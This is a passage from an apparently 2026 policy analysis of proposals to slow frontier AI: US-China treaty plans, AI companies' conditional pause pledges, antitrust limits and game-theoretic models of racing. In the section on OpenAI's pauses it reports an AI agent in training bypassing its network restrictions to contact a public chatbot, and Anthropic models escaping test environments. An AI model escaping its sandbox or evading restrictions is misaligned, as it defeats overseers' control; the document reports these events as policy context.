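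China may also not think that it is losing. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, lists industries in which China leads, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. A confident, rising China might see no need for one of the most invasive agreements in history. One of Plan A's authors conceded in reply that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or if it did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he said the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind generally does.

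If he is right, an enforced tie can appeal only to the country that is behind, and the leader needs another reason to sign. Kokotajlo's reason is that superintelligence threatens the country that builds it. He told Rodriguez and Cox that a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode on it by accident and are little use to a president who wants to become a dictator. Under current conditions, however, he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on their makers, and that a leader who did control them could end American democracy. Plan A therefore depends on Washington having much the same fear that MIRI's treaty relies on.

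Friedman doubts that fear would be enough for Beijing either. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under an international arrangement that exposed sensitive research and constrained their military. The paper assumes that better information will correct China's present attitude, and that assumption could be wrong. Mowshowitz says the discussion could use more Chinese perspectives.

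A country could also sign an agreement and then cheat. The authors put a secret project's chance of winning below 10 percent and conclude that cheating would not be worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would benefit from slowing America down even if its secret project failed, so it could gain by signing and cheating. That incentive makes China more likely to sign, but it also makes its signature weaker evidence that it would comply.

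Agreeing on the details of a deal could be as hard as agreeing to one in principle. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the worst dispute will be over a later part of the plan, which caps the number of robots in each country. China would lose much of its lead if the caps were based on population, and the United States would object if they were based on how many robots each country already had.

Plan A does not say how the two governments would settle such disputes. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that the plan describes in detail how each side could destroy the other's data centres, but has almost no rules for deciding what to allow. In one episode, nations effectively vote on a training method, with votes weighted by "bargaining clout". A government that signed would give its main rival the power to cripple its economy, and would want to know what happens before anyone uses that power.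 Plan A's author replied that he would welcome a better procedure, and that settling disputes case by case would still improve on the present. That may be true, but it does not answer the objection that governments will hesitate to sign without such rules. MIRI's draft has voting rules, though the two countries that matter most might reject them.

### A halt or a slower climb

MIRI wants to stop development before AI can automate AI research, while Plan A would continue well past that point and stop at the level of top human experts. MIRI would also ban much of the research that Plan A would publish. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, estimates that full transparency would leak 38 percent of progress to secret projects in usable form, compared with 7 percent under the strictest secrecy. He accepts this leakage because he thinks such projects would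 have too few chips to exploit what they learned.

MIRI's proposed halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Plan A aims to restart development in 2040, but Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Both plans would therefore wait for a solution to alignment, but Plan A places more urgency on finding one.

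They are in a hurry because they expect the agreement to decay. One of them thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that a slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If time is limited, they would rather use it to have expert-level AIs work on alignment. Scher and colleagues accept that their halt might not last long enough, but they call relying on AI to solve alignment "an irresponsible gamble". An AI capable enough to solve it might already be too dangerous to use.

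The choice between Plan A and a full halt depends largely on whether people can get honest, useful alignment research out of AIs at about the human level. If they can, ten years under Plan A would achieve far more than a ten-year halt. Kokotajlo thinks a decade of work by human researchers alone would probably not be enough. If people cannot get such research from AIs, Plan A would leave the world close to superintelligence, with far more computing power than before and still no way to control such a system. A co-author wrote in the comments on the plan's announcement that a full halt "might even be better than Plan A".

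### Countries outside the deal

If one superintelligence could kill everyone, an agreement can fail because a single country refuses to sign. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but left everyone else free to continue, MIRI thinks the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The nuclear record is discouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and generally gets credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived those failures so far, but if MIRI is right about the danger, a single failure of a treaty against superintelligence could kill everyone.

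The response in both plans is that a holdout could not get enough chips. This is persuasive for the next few years, because so few companies can make the best chips. It becomes less persuasive as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, which is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well. If a holdout made progress anyway, the coalition would have to stop it by sabotage or force. The United States and China together could probably do that to a small country, but the threat would be much less credible against another nuclear power.

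The countries that supply the chips are in a stronger position. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that other nations' participation "isn't strictly necessary", though the relevant factories are in the United States, China or states that they closely control. Friedman answers that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have interests and leverage of their own, and would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology. Canada and Mongolia might also object to hosting a rival superpower's data centres as hostages. Séb Krier, a critic who once worked for the British government, asked what would happen to Taiwan.

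Friedman seems right about the chipmaking countries, because the deal would need their help from the start. Kokotajlo is closer to this view than Alexander is, and told Rodriguez and Cox that the agreement should eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Governments with neither would have much less bargaining power.

### Enforcement inside China

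Dodge and Hochberg predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would choose not to enforce a treaty. The party might also fail to enforce one that it meant to keep. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this objection to *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI. The post argues that the treaty has a good chance of struggling in China because its provisions rest on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work.

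Friedman argues that a state can be very capable at some tasks and poor at others. China's government is good at directing companies, allocating land and power, and mobilising industry. It is much less suited to independent audits, truthful disclosure of military-linked work, or outside limits on the party's discretion. Krier likewise doubts Plan A's promise that the public in both countries could see what regulators were doing and why.

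Friedman argues that some parts of a treaty should be easier to enforce in China than in the United States. Beijing could order companies to move their chips to registered sites, whereas American owners might fight a similar order in court. MIRI's research ban would be harder to enforce there, because it relies partly on whistleblowers and interviews with scientists. A Chinese researcher who told foreign inspectors about a secret state project would take an enormous personal risk.

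Plan A is designed to depend on Chinese institutions as little as possible. American auditors would inspect Chinese data centres directly, and Chinese auditors would inspect American ones, so neither government would have to believe the other's regulators. Friedman replies that both would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors.

Mutual inspection also works only for rules that each government wants the other to obey. Washington cares a lot about whether China is training a forbidden model, but much less about whether China respects its own citizens' privacy, and Beijing has the same priorities toward the United States. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* predicts that governments would drop the plan's privacy protections. This makes those provisions weak, but the limits on training do not depend on them.

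### An unusually wise America

Alexander acknowledges that America is wise in Plan A "by narrative fiat". Richard Ngo, who commented on the plan during its drafting, called it "selective optimism" and said readers could not easily tell which parts were recommendations and which were there for realism. Friedman objects that the president in the story quickly compels companies to obey, reorganises their data centres and binds the country for a decade. A real president would have to deal with Congress, the courts and the companies' owners, and would need the Senate's consent for a formal treaty. Friedman would begin with crisis hotlines, notifications and limited inspections, and treat Plan A as a distant possible endpoint, an approach close to MIRI's staged route.

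A recommendation has to describe good choices, but a story in which America chooses well is not evidence that it will. Mowshowitz offers some evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments adopted lockdowns and enormous cash payments that had seemed unthinkable a few months earlier. This shows how quickly a frightened government can act at home, but it is weaker evidence that rivals can reach a deal, since each country could impose a lockdown without any other country's agreement.

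Kokotajlo has since come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, a sequence similar to Tegmark's. He expects this to slow China as well. The United States could act before reaching an agreement, though its president would still have to want to slow down.

Plan A places the deal in 2029, after President Trump's term ends, so his refusal in September 2026 to slow AI development does not contradict it. But Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, there is about an even chance that the process the deal is meant to prevent will have started before the next president takes office.

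## The view that developers should slow only if others do

The companies that build frontier AI could slow down without waiting for a president or a treaty. During 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came to roughly agree that a slowdown would be good, but that one company stopping alone would achieve little. They therefore want governments and companies to create ways for everyone to slow down together. They accept the race argument's premise that rivals will not stop unprompted, but think rivals might stop as part of a deal.

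### How the position developed

In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Amodei said there that he too would like more time, but an enforceable agreement with a geopolitical adversary was very hard to get. He added that if China could not buy the chips, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

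The next month Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. These commitments had been part of its safety policy, first published in 2023.

In June the company said what would persuade it to stop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and the co-founder Jack Clark, reported that the company's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of its new code, and warned that recursive self-improvement might come soon. For a pause to be meaningful, they wrote:

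- Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, must agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each must be able to verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement must specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates.

They wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably stopped. They acknowledged that a single company could pause immediately, but thought this would mostly change which company leads. If the least cautious developers caught up, they thought, everyone could be less safe.

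OpenAI published its own plan, *Built for broad benefit*, four days later. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when necessary. Yet the same plan made an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's three main goals. They wrote that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, and argued that people will need such systems to make enough progress on alignment.

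On 28 July, employees of several companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" with which people could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, when the GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day. It had 1,324 by early August, when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it.

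According to Axios, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Support was uneven. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced an early tally, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously missing. Meta's chief scientist signed, but on the same day Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

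Because the statement asks only for an option, people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous now could all sign it. Nate Soares of MIRI thought this made it too mild. He objected to the opening sentence, which says that a good outcome from AI "is not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz largely agreed about the danger but defended the wording because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer senior people.

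By September OpenAI's leaders were saying more about acting alone. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place. He also wrote that OpenAI was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) offered to develop industry standards with other companies, with or without government support.

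Altman then told Fortune that Trump and Xi would deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI. He did not expect the deal to be hard, and compared it to "a one-page document". *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) quotes him and dismisses the idea with "If only." He may have had a fairly modest deal in mind. In the same interview, as reported by Ma (2026) in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, he said it would be a wonderful accomplishment if the two countries could just agree on "some shared standards and testing". One page might be enough for that, but it could hardly hold the triggers, inspections and adjudication that Anthropic had asked for in June.

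### What happened when OpenAI paused alone

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026 without waiting for anyone else. These pauses give some evidence on whether a company can bear the consequences of slowing down by itself.

The first followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to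 frontier research", and it estimated that its new monitoring system added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitored.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in training bypassed its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), says that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its newest models, testing them, and running them with tools. It abandoned the training run in which the incident occurred and planned to start a new one. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

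None of OpenAI's competitors announced a matching pause. Anthropic slowed some of its work that summer, but because of its own incidents. It had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had escaped the test environment. According to 北京商报, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training.

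The first pause does not seem to have hurt OpenAI much commercially. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, and so many people were using it that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Axios had written in July that no single company could afford to slow down alone, which looks wrong for a pause of a few weeks. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the letter's signatories, "They could just stop," and he was right at least about short pauses.

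However, OpenAI's short pause is weak evidence about whether a company could stop for a year to let alignment research or governments catch up and still stay in front. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of the seven-month American lead, and far less than the year or two that Amodei wants. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to pause, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. It stopped to repair particular faults and could resume once it had fixed them. A company that stopped for a year would bear most of the burden itself but share the benefit with everyone.

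Anthropic had also argued that a lone pause would not start a wider deliberation. Within a month of OpenAI's August announcement, Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns, and Altman raised the idea at a staff meeting of a joint pause with rival companies. But the Hugging Face break-in, several resignations and widely shared warnings from former employees came in the same period, so it is hard to know how much the pause contributed.

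### The dispute over motives

Critics suspect that AI companies talk about slowing down because it is good for business. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at Fudan University's centre for AI governance in Shanghai, makes the most detailed case. In late May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. On 1 June it filed confidentially for a share offering, and three days later it published its call for a pause. The researchers argue that Anthropic's reputation for safety sets it apart from competitors and raises its valuation. They add that the figures it cited as evidence of danger, such as the share of code that Claude writes, also advertise its technology to investors.

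Critics also point to Anthropic's conduct. Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, when his company was much smaller. On 9 June, five days after its own call, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Fudan researchers describe this as a "misalignment" with that call and say the company has offered only a vague willingness to take part in a pause. David Sacks goes further and accuses the company of regulatory capture.

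The timing is suggestive, but it would look much the same if Anthropic were sincere. The company had grown quickly because its models had become much more capable, which was also its reason for concern. A real pause would stop it from developing the products its investors were paying for. Anthropic has also accepted losses over its principles before. As the Fudan researchers themselves recount, it refused to lift two limits on the US military's use of Claude. The government then restricted Anthropic's business, which the company said could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The researchers treat this refusal as brand-building too. It is hard to see what Anthropic could have done to show a different motive if seeking revenue and giving it up both count as evidence of a commercial one.

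The June releases did not break any promise, because Anthropic had said it would stop only if others did. But that condition also makes the position undemanding, since it does not require Anthropic to stop while others continue.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, pressed this point on 18 November by organising a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), reported the charge that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the commitments Anthropic had dropped in February. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, and the centre counted more than 1,000 by 24 November.

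Anthropic's best defence is that if it stopped, less careful companies would lead. This could be true, but any company could make the same claim. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors, in which case each will conclude that it should keep going. They cannot all be the most careful, so an outsider would need evidence that Anthropic's lead makes the others more careful, and that this outweighs the pressure its progress puts on them to hurry.

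A company's motives matter when deciding whether to trust it, but they matter less to whether a joint slowdown would work. If all the frontier companies had to stop under the same terms, and others could check that they had, a company that joined to raise its share price would be as bound as one that joined out of fear. A pause could still favour the leading companies by keeping newcomers out, so the terms would need to address that.

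### Whether companies may legally agree to pause

Competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking American antitrust law. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harms. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

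Even a court that weighed benefits and harms might refuse to count safety as a benefit. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and an industry may not decide otherwise. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient where the risks from AI are catastrophic, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

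The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead uses the example of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, but high if the companies sign a contract with one another. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. The features that would keep developers to a pause, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for defecting, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an unlawful agreement existed.

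On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. According to Felstead, the plaintiffs would have to show an actual agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of one. However, the suit could make companies more cautious even if it fails.

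The government could remove most of the antitrust problem. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, could publish guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they would accept. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) welcomed the idea, though they opposed a formal exemption. Guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Felstead's cleaner solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross certain thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In June, he thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon.

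Antitrust law therefore gives the companies a good reason to take their request to the federal government. But it does not explain why a company that thinks the danger is grave should keep going at full speed, since any of them can legally slow down alone.

### Why the company heads do not simply arrange it

In April, before most of these statements, the researcher Katja Grace asked in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) why anyone thought coordination was so hard. She points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei say AI poses a huge risk while racing to build it. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one was on a team that won a world championship in the negotiation game Diplomacy. She asks whether, if the four decided together to pause, they would really fail to win over the other people they needed or to work out the policing. Those people include the leader of China, about whom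 she writes, "None of the CEOs have his phone number?" She suspects the four are not trying very hard.

Grace's question covers two negotiations, and events have now partly answered it for the one with China. On 14 September, soon after Altman's interview, both governments dismissed the idea of a slowdown. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, and a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The executives have no authority to promise Beijing anything about chips or inspections, so their wealth and talent help them less here than Grace implies. But her complaint that they could try harder still seems fair, because a public remark about a Nobel Prize is not a serious diplomatic effort.

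A negotiation among American companies looks easier. Companies often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, but Thorbecke (2026) observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the strongest pressure on them seems to come from one another. If the leading American companies slowed down together by a month or two, they would probably still be ahead of China. This slowdown would fall well short of what Amodei wants, but it would be several times longer than either of OpenAI's pauses, and no foreign government would have to agree to it. Amodei's remark at Davos implies that he thinks such an arrangement with Hassabis is possible.

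Antitrust law is one obstacle to coordination among the four companies, and another is that they do not all want the same thing. Musk's company was missing from the July letter, and the chief executive of Meta, which Grace leaves out, opposes much of the case for restraint. Any company that kept going could gain customers and staff from the rest. Still, the leading companies could have announced separate slowdowns with similar rules and let others join, which is safer than signing a contract, according to Felstead's analysis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, suggested something similar when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He wanted companies to voluntarily start designing ways to coordinate before the government was involved.

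### Whether "if others do" commits anyone to anything

For now, a developer loses nothing by promising to slow down if others verifiably do so. Nobody has a system that could verify a frontier-wide pause, so the condition cannot be met. Anthropic also words its position as a forecast of its own behaviour ("we expect that we would"), and has not said what test result or event would make it call for a pause.

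Anthropic's condition is demanding as well as vague. It requires developers "at or near the frontier" in multiple countries to stop. If that includes Chinese companies seven months behind, any one of them could release everyone else from the promise by refusing, which would give the least willing developer something like a veto.

Rivals also learn little about a company from such a promise. In an assurance game, a company that would gladly stop alongside its rivals has good reason to say so. But a company that planned to keep going would make the same promise, because it would also like its rivals to stop. To tell the two apart, rivals have to look for actions that put a company at some disadvantage.

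There is a little evidence of this kind. OpenAI delayed its research and used computing power for monitoring. Anthropic promised in June to help build the systems that a credible pause would require, and has since adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new model to help build later ones. These are real sacrifices, but small for companies of this size, and both are still working to automate AI research as quickly as they think they safely can.

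The statements could still matter politically. A senator or a Chinese official who wants limits can now quote the companies' chief scientists, and executives who have asked for the power to slow down would find it awkward to oppose a government that offered it. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote when he signed the letter that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Someone who agrees can support building the means to verify a pause without first deciding whether the companies are sincere.

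The companies could also make the promise harder to break. They could name the dangerous abilities that would make them stop, admit outside inspectors to their data centres before their competitors do, and set a date by which they would try a short joint slowdown. A month would be long enough to find out whether the others kept to it, and a company that had been cheated could probably still recover.

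## Whether racing is in each side's interest

A country is most likely to keep an agreement to slow down if it would lose by racing on. Whether it would lose depends on what each side stands to gain and lose by racing. The number of capable people racing is weak evidence that racing is worthwhile, although many people assume it must be for that reason. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the racers to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A bystander learns little about the contents from the cities' hurry.

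### Three games

Grace (2022) makes this comparison with three simple games in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Two players each choose whether to build, and a player who builds gives up 1 unit. In the first game, an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, but if both build, neither takes anything. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| Arms race | B abstains | B builds |
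|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| A builds | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. By building, A gets 9 instead of 0 if B abstains, and −1 instead of −10 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and each gets −1, even though each would get 0 if both abstained.

In the second game, AI is certain to destroy everything if anyone builds it. Each player then loses 10, and a builder also loses the 1 it spent.

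| Suicide race | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0, 0 | −10, −11 |
| A builds | −11, −10 | −11, −11 |

Now neither player gains by building, even if the other builds. The third game lies halfway between these two, with a 50 percent chance of disaster if anyone builds. If the players survive, the rules of the arms race apply again.

| Safety-or-suicide race | B abstains | B builds |
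|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each player's best choice is to copy the other, which makes this an assurance game.

### How dangerous AI has to be

The same rules work for any probability of disaster, p. A lone builder spends 1, then gains 10 if there is no disaster and loses 10 if there is, so its expected payoff is 10(1 − p) − 10p − 1, or 9 − 20p. If both build, each has an expected payoff of −1 − 10p. A player who abstains while the other builds loses 10 whether the rival wins or disaster strikes.

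| Chance of disaster p | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0, 0 | −10, 9 − 20p |
| A builds | 9 − 20p, −10 | −1 − 10p, −1 − 10p |

If B abstains, A gains by building only when 9 − 20p is more than 0, which means p is below 0.45. If B builds, A gains by building too only when −1 − 10p is more than −10, which means p is below 0.9. The game therefore changes twice as p rises:

- Below 0.45, it is a prisoner's dilemma.
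- Between 0.45 and 0.9, it is an assurance game.
- Above 0.9, neither player gains by building, whatever the other does.

Grace compares the last case to eating sand, which almost everyone avoids without a treaty because they know it would be bad for them. Governments in that position would need little more than good information to avoid racing.

These numbers are only illustrative. Grace notes that the harm of human extinction would not be ten times the cost of AI research, and the thresholds depend heavily on the stakes. Suppose a lone winner gained 30 units, because superintelligence brought new wealth as well as the rival's possessions, while the loser still lost 10. The game would then remain a prisoner's dilemma until p reached 0.725. With a prize of 100, it would remain one until 0.9, and the assurance game would disappear. A worse disaster lowers the threshold. If it meant a loss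 of 100 units and the prize stayed at 10, the prisoner's dilemma would end at about 0.08.

The racers could also gain less than they expect. Mateusz describes a race that leaves neither side able to dominate the other. After paying for the race and running its risks, they end up in a stand-off like the Cold War.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, argues that the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the probability of disaster, p, exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster. The essay replies to Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By this formula, the threshold is 50 percent only if disaster is as bad as winning is good. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold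 falls to 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 percent. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. The essay concludes that by the company heads' own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible.

That conclusion is of limited use because governments would have to make the agreement, and Trump calls the danger a hoax. A leader's personal interests may also differ from humanity's. One reader commented that for an individual decision-maker, getting superintelligence quickly could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. The author doubted that government leaders think this way but said that company heads might.

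*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using AI chips to enforce agreements, suggests valuing victory at no more than 1.5 if what a country keeps under an agreement is worth 1. This assumes that states care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a government would need about a 75 percent chance of winning before cheating looked rational (0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 is roughly 1). But if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, victory could be worth up to 10, and a one-in-nine chance of winning would be enough. An ambitious government could therefore break an agreement even if it fully understood the danger.

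### If the rival will build anyway

Grace reports that her friends usually reply that we should race if there is any chance of surviving, the other side will build anyway, and our victory would be somewhat better than theirs. Her own numbers partly support this argument, because building is the better choice against a rival who is certain to build until p reaches 0.9.

The threshold remains 0.9 however bad the disaster is. If the disaster lowers each player's payoff by D, a player who joins the race can expect −1 − Dp, and one who stays out can expect −10(1 − p) − Dp. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels.

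*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) develops this into a formal argument for why fear will not stop the race. In its model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The second to deploy gets almost nothing, and a disaster hurts both equally. Tan finds a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect a net loss. This region grows as the disaster gets worse. Tan also predicts that accidents short of extinction would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. If Tan is right, the crisis that Chatham House expects to lead governments to negotiate might not do so.

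But Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating and that nobody can deter it. This rules out successful negotiation from the start, so his result cannot show that negotiation would fail. In Grace's table, he considers only the column in which B builds, while a treaty is meant to move both players out of that column. Tan thinks that sharing the prize could close the suicide region, since a player who expected a large enough share would have no reason to hurry, but governments would presumably have to agree on the shares.

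The disaster term also cancels only if a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Suppose a lone builder runs a 10 percent risk of disaster, but a race raises it to 15 percent because both sides cut corners. Joining the race means losing 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 9 from the rival winning, which saves 8 units but adds five percentage points of risk. If disaster would be a loss of more than 160 units, 16 times the loss from the rival winning, staying out is better. Brundage's evidence that companies shortened their testing under competition suggests that the extra risk is real, though nobody knows how large it is.

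Grace reaches a similar result with a second model, in which each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities. She chose inputs that seem to favour racing:

- Unaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future.
- If there is such a lock-in, the opponent has a 5 percent chance of choosing something terrible, while the player never does.
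- If AGI is aligned, the opponent still has a 5 percent chance of wasting most of its value.
- A player that moves from no safety work to full safety work cuts its chance of winning from 50 percent to zero.
- The opponent puts everything into capabilities.
- Half of the player's safety work also makes the opponent's AI safer.

The player still does best by putting everything into safety. It is then certain to lose the race, but it brings the opponent halfway to full safety, which is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system.

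Grace calls her models flawed and says that the answer changes with many of the inputs. The most disputable are the 5 percent chance that the opponent misuses AI and the assumption that half of one side's safety work carries over to the other. Aschenbrenner, who fears a permanent dictatorship, would put the chance of misuse far higher. How much safety work carries over depends on whether Chinese developers would adopt American safety methods, which would be easier if American companies published them. Still, a rival's determination to race does not by itself make racing the best choice, even for a selfish player.

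### When the two sides disagree about the danger

So far both players have had the same estimate of p. If their estimates differ, a race can start even when only one of them would gain by building alone. Suppose Washington puts p at 0.2 and Beijing puts it at 0.6. By their own estimates, Washington would gain 5 by building alone and Beijing would lose 3. Both prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 0, to a race, which Washington values at −3 and Beijing at −7. But Washington would do better by cheating and building alone. Beijing can see this, so it builds too, since −7 is better than the −10 it would get by abstaining while Washington builds.

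A treaty could deter Washington from cheating by punishing it, if the expected penalty exceeded what Washington gains by building alone. That gain is 9 − 20p, or 5 units when p is 0.2. Persuading Washington with evidence of danger could also help the agreement hold, because in this game each rise of ten percentage points in its estimate of p lowers the penalty needed by 2 units. At an estimate of 0.4, a penalty of just over 1 unit would be enough, and above 0.45 no penalty would be needed.

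Each side will struggle to persuade the other that frontier AI is dangerous, because each benefits if the other is too frightened to build. Beijing and Washington therefore both have reason to discount the other's warnings, even if they are true. Some Chinese experts, for example, saw American talk of a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. An experiment that Chinese researchers could repeat on their own models would be more convincing than an American official's word.

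Each government also has to know what the other believes. If both put p at 0.6 but each thinks the other puts it at 0.2, each will expect the other to build, and both will race needlessly. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) argue that the two countries need ways to establish common knowledge of the risks and to verify each other's commitments. Joint testing might provide some of that common knowledge, since both sides would see the same result and know that the other had seen it.

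### Knowing how close the rival is

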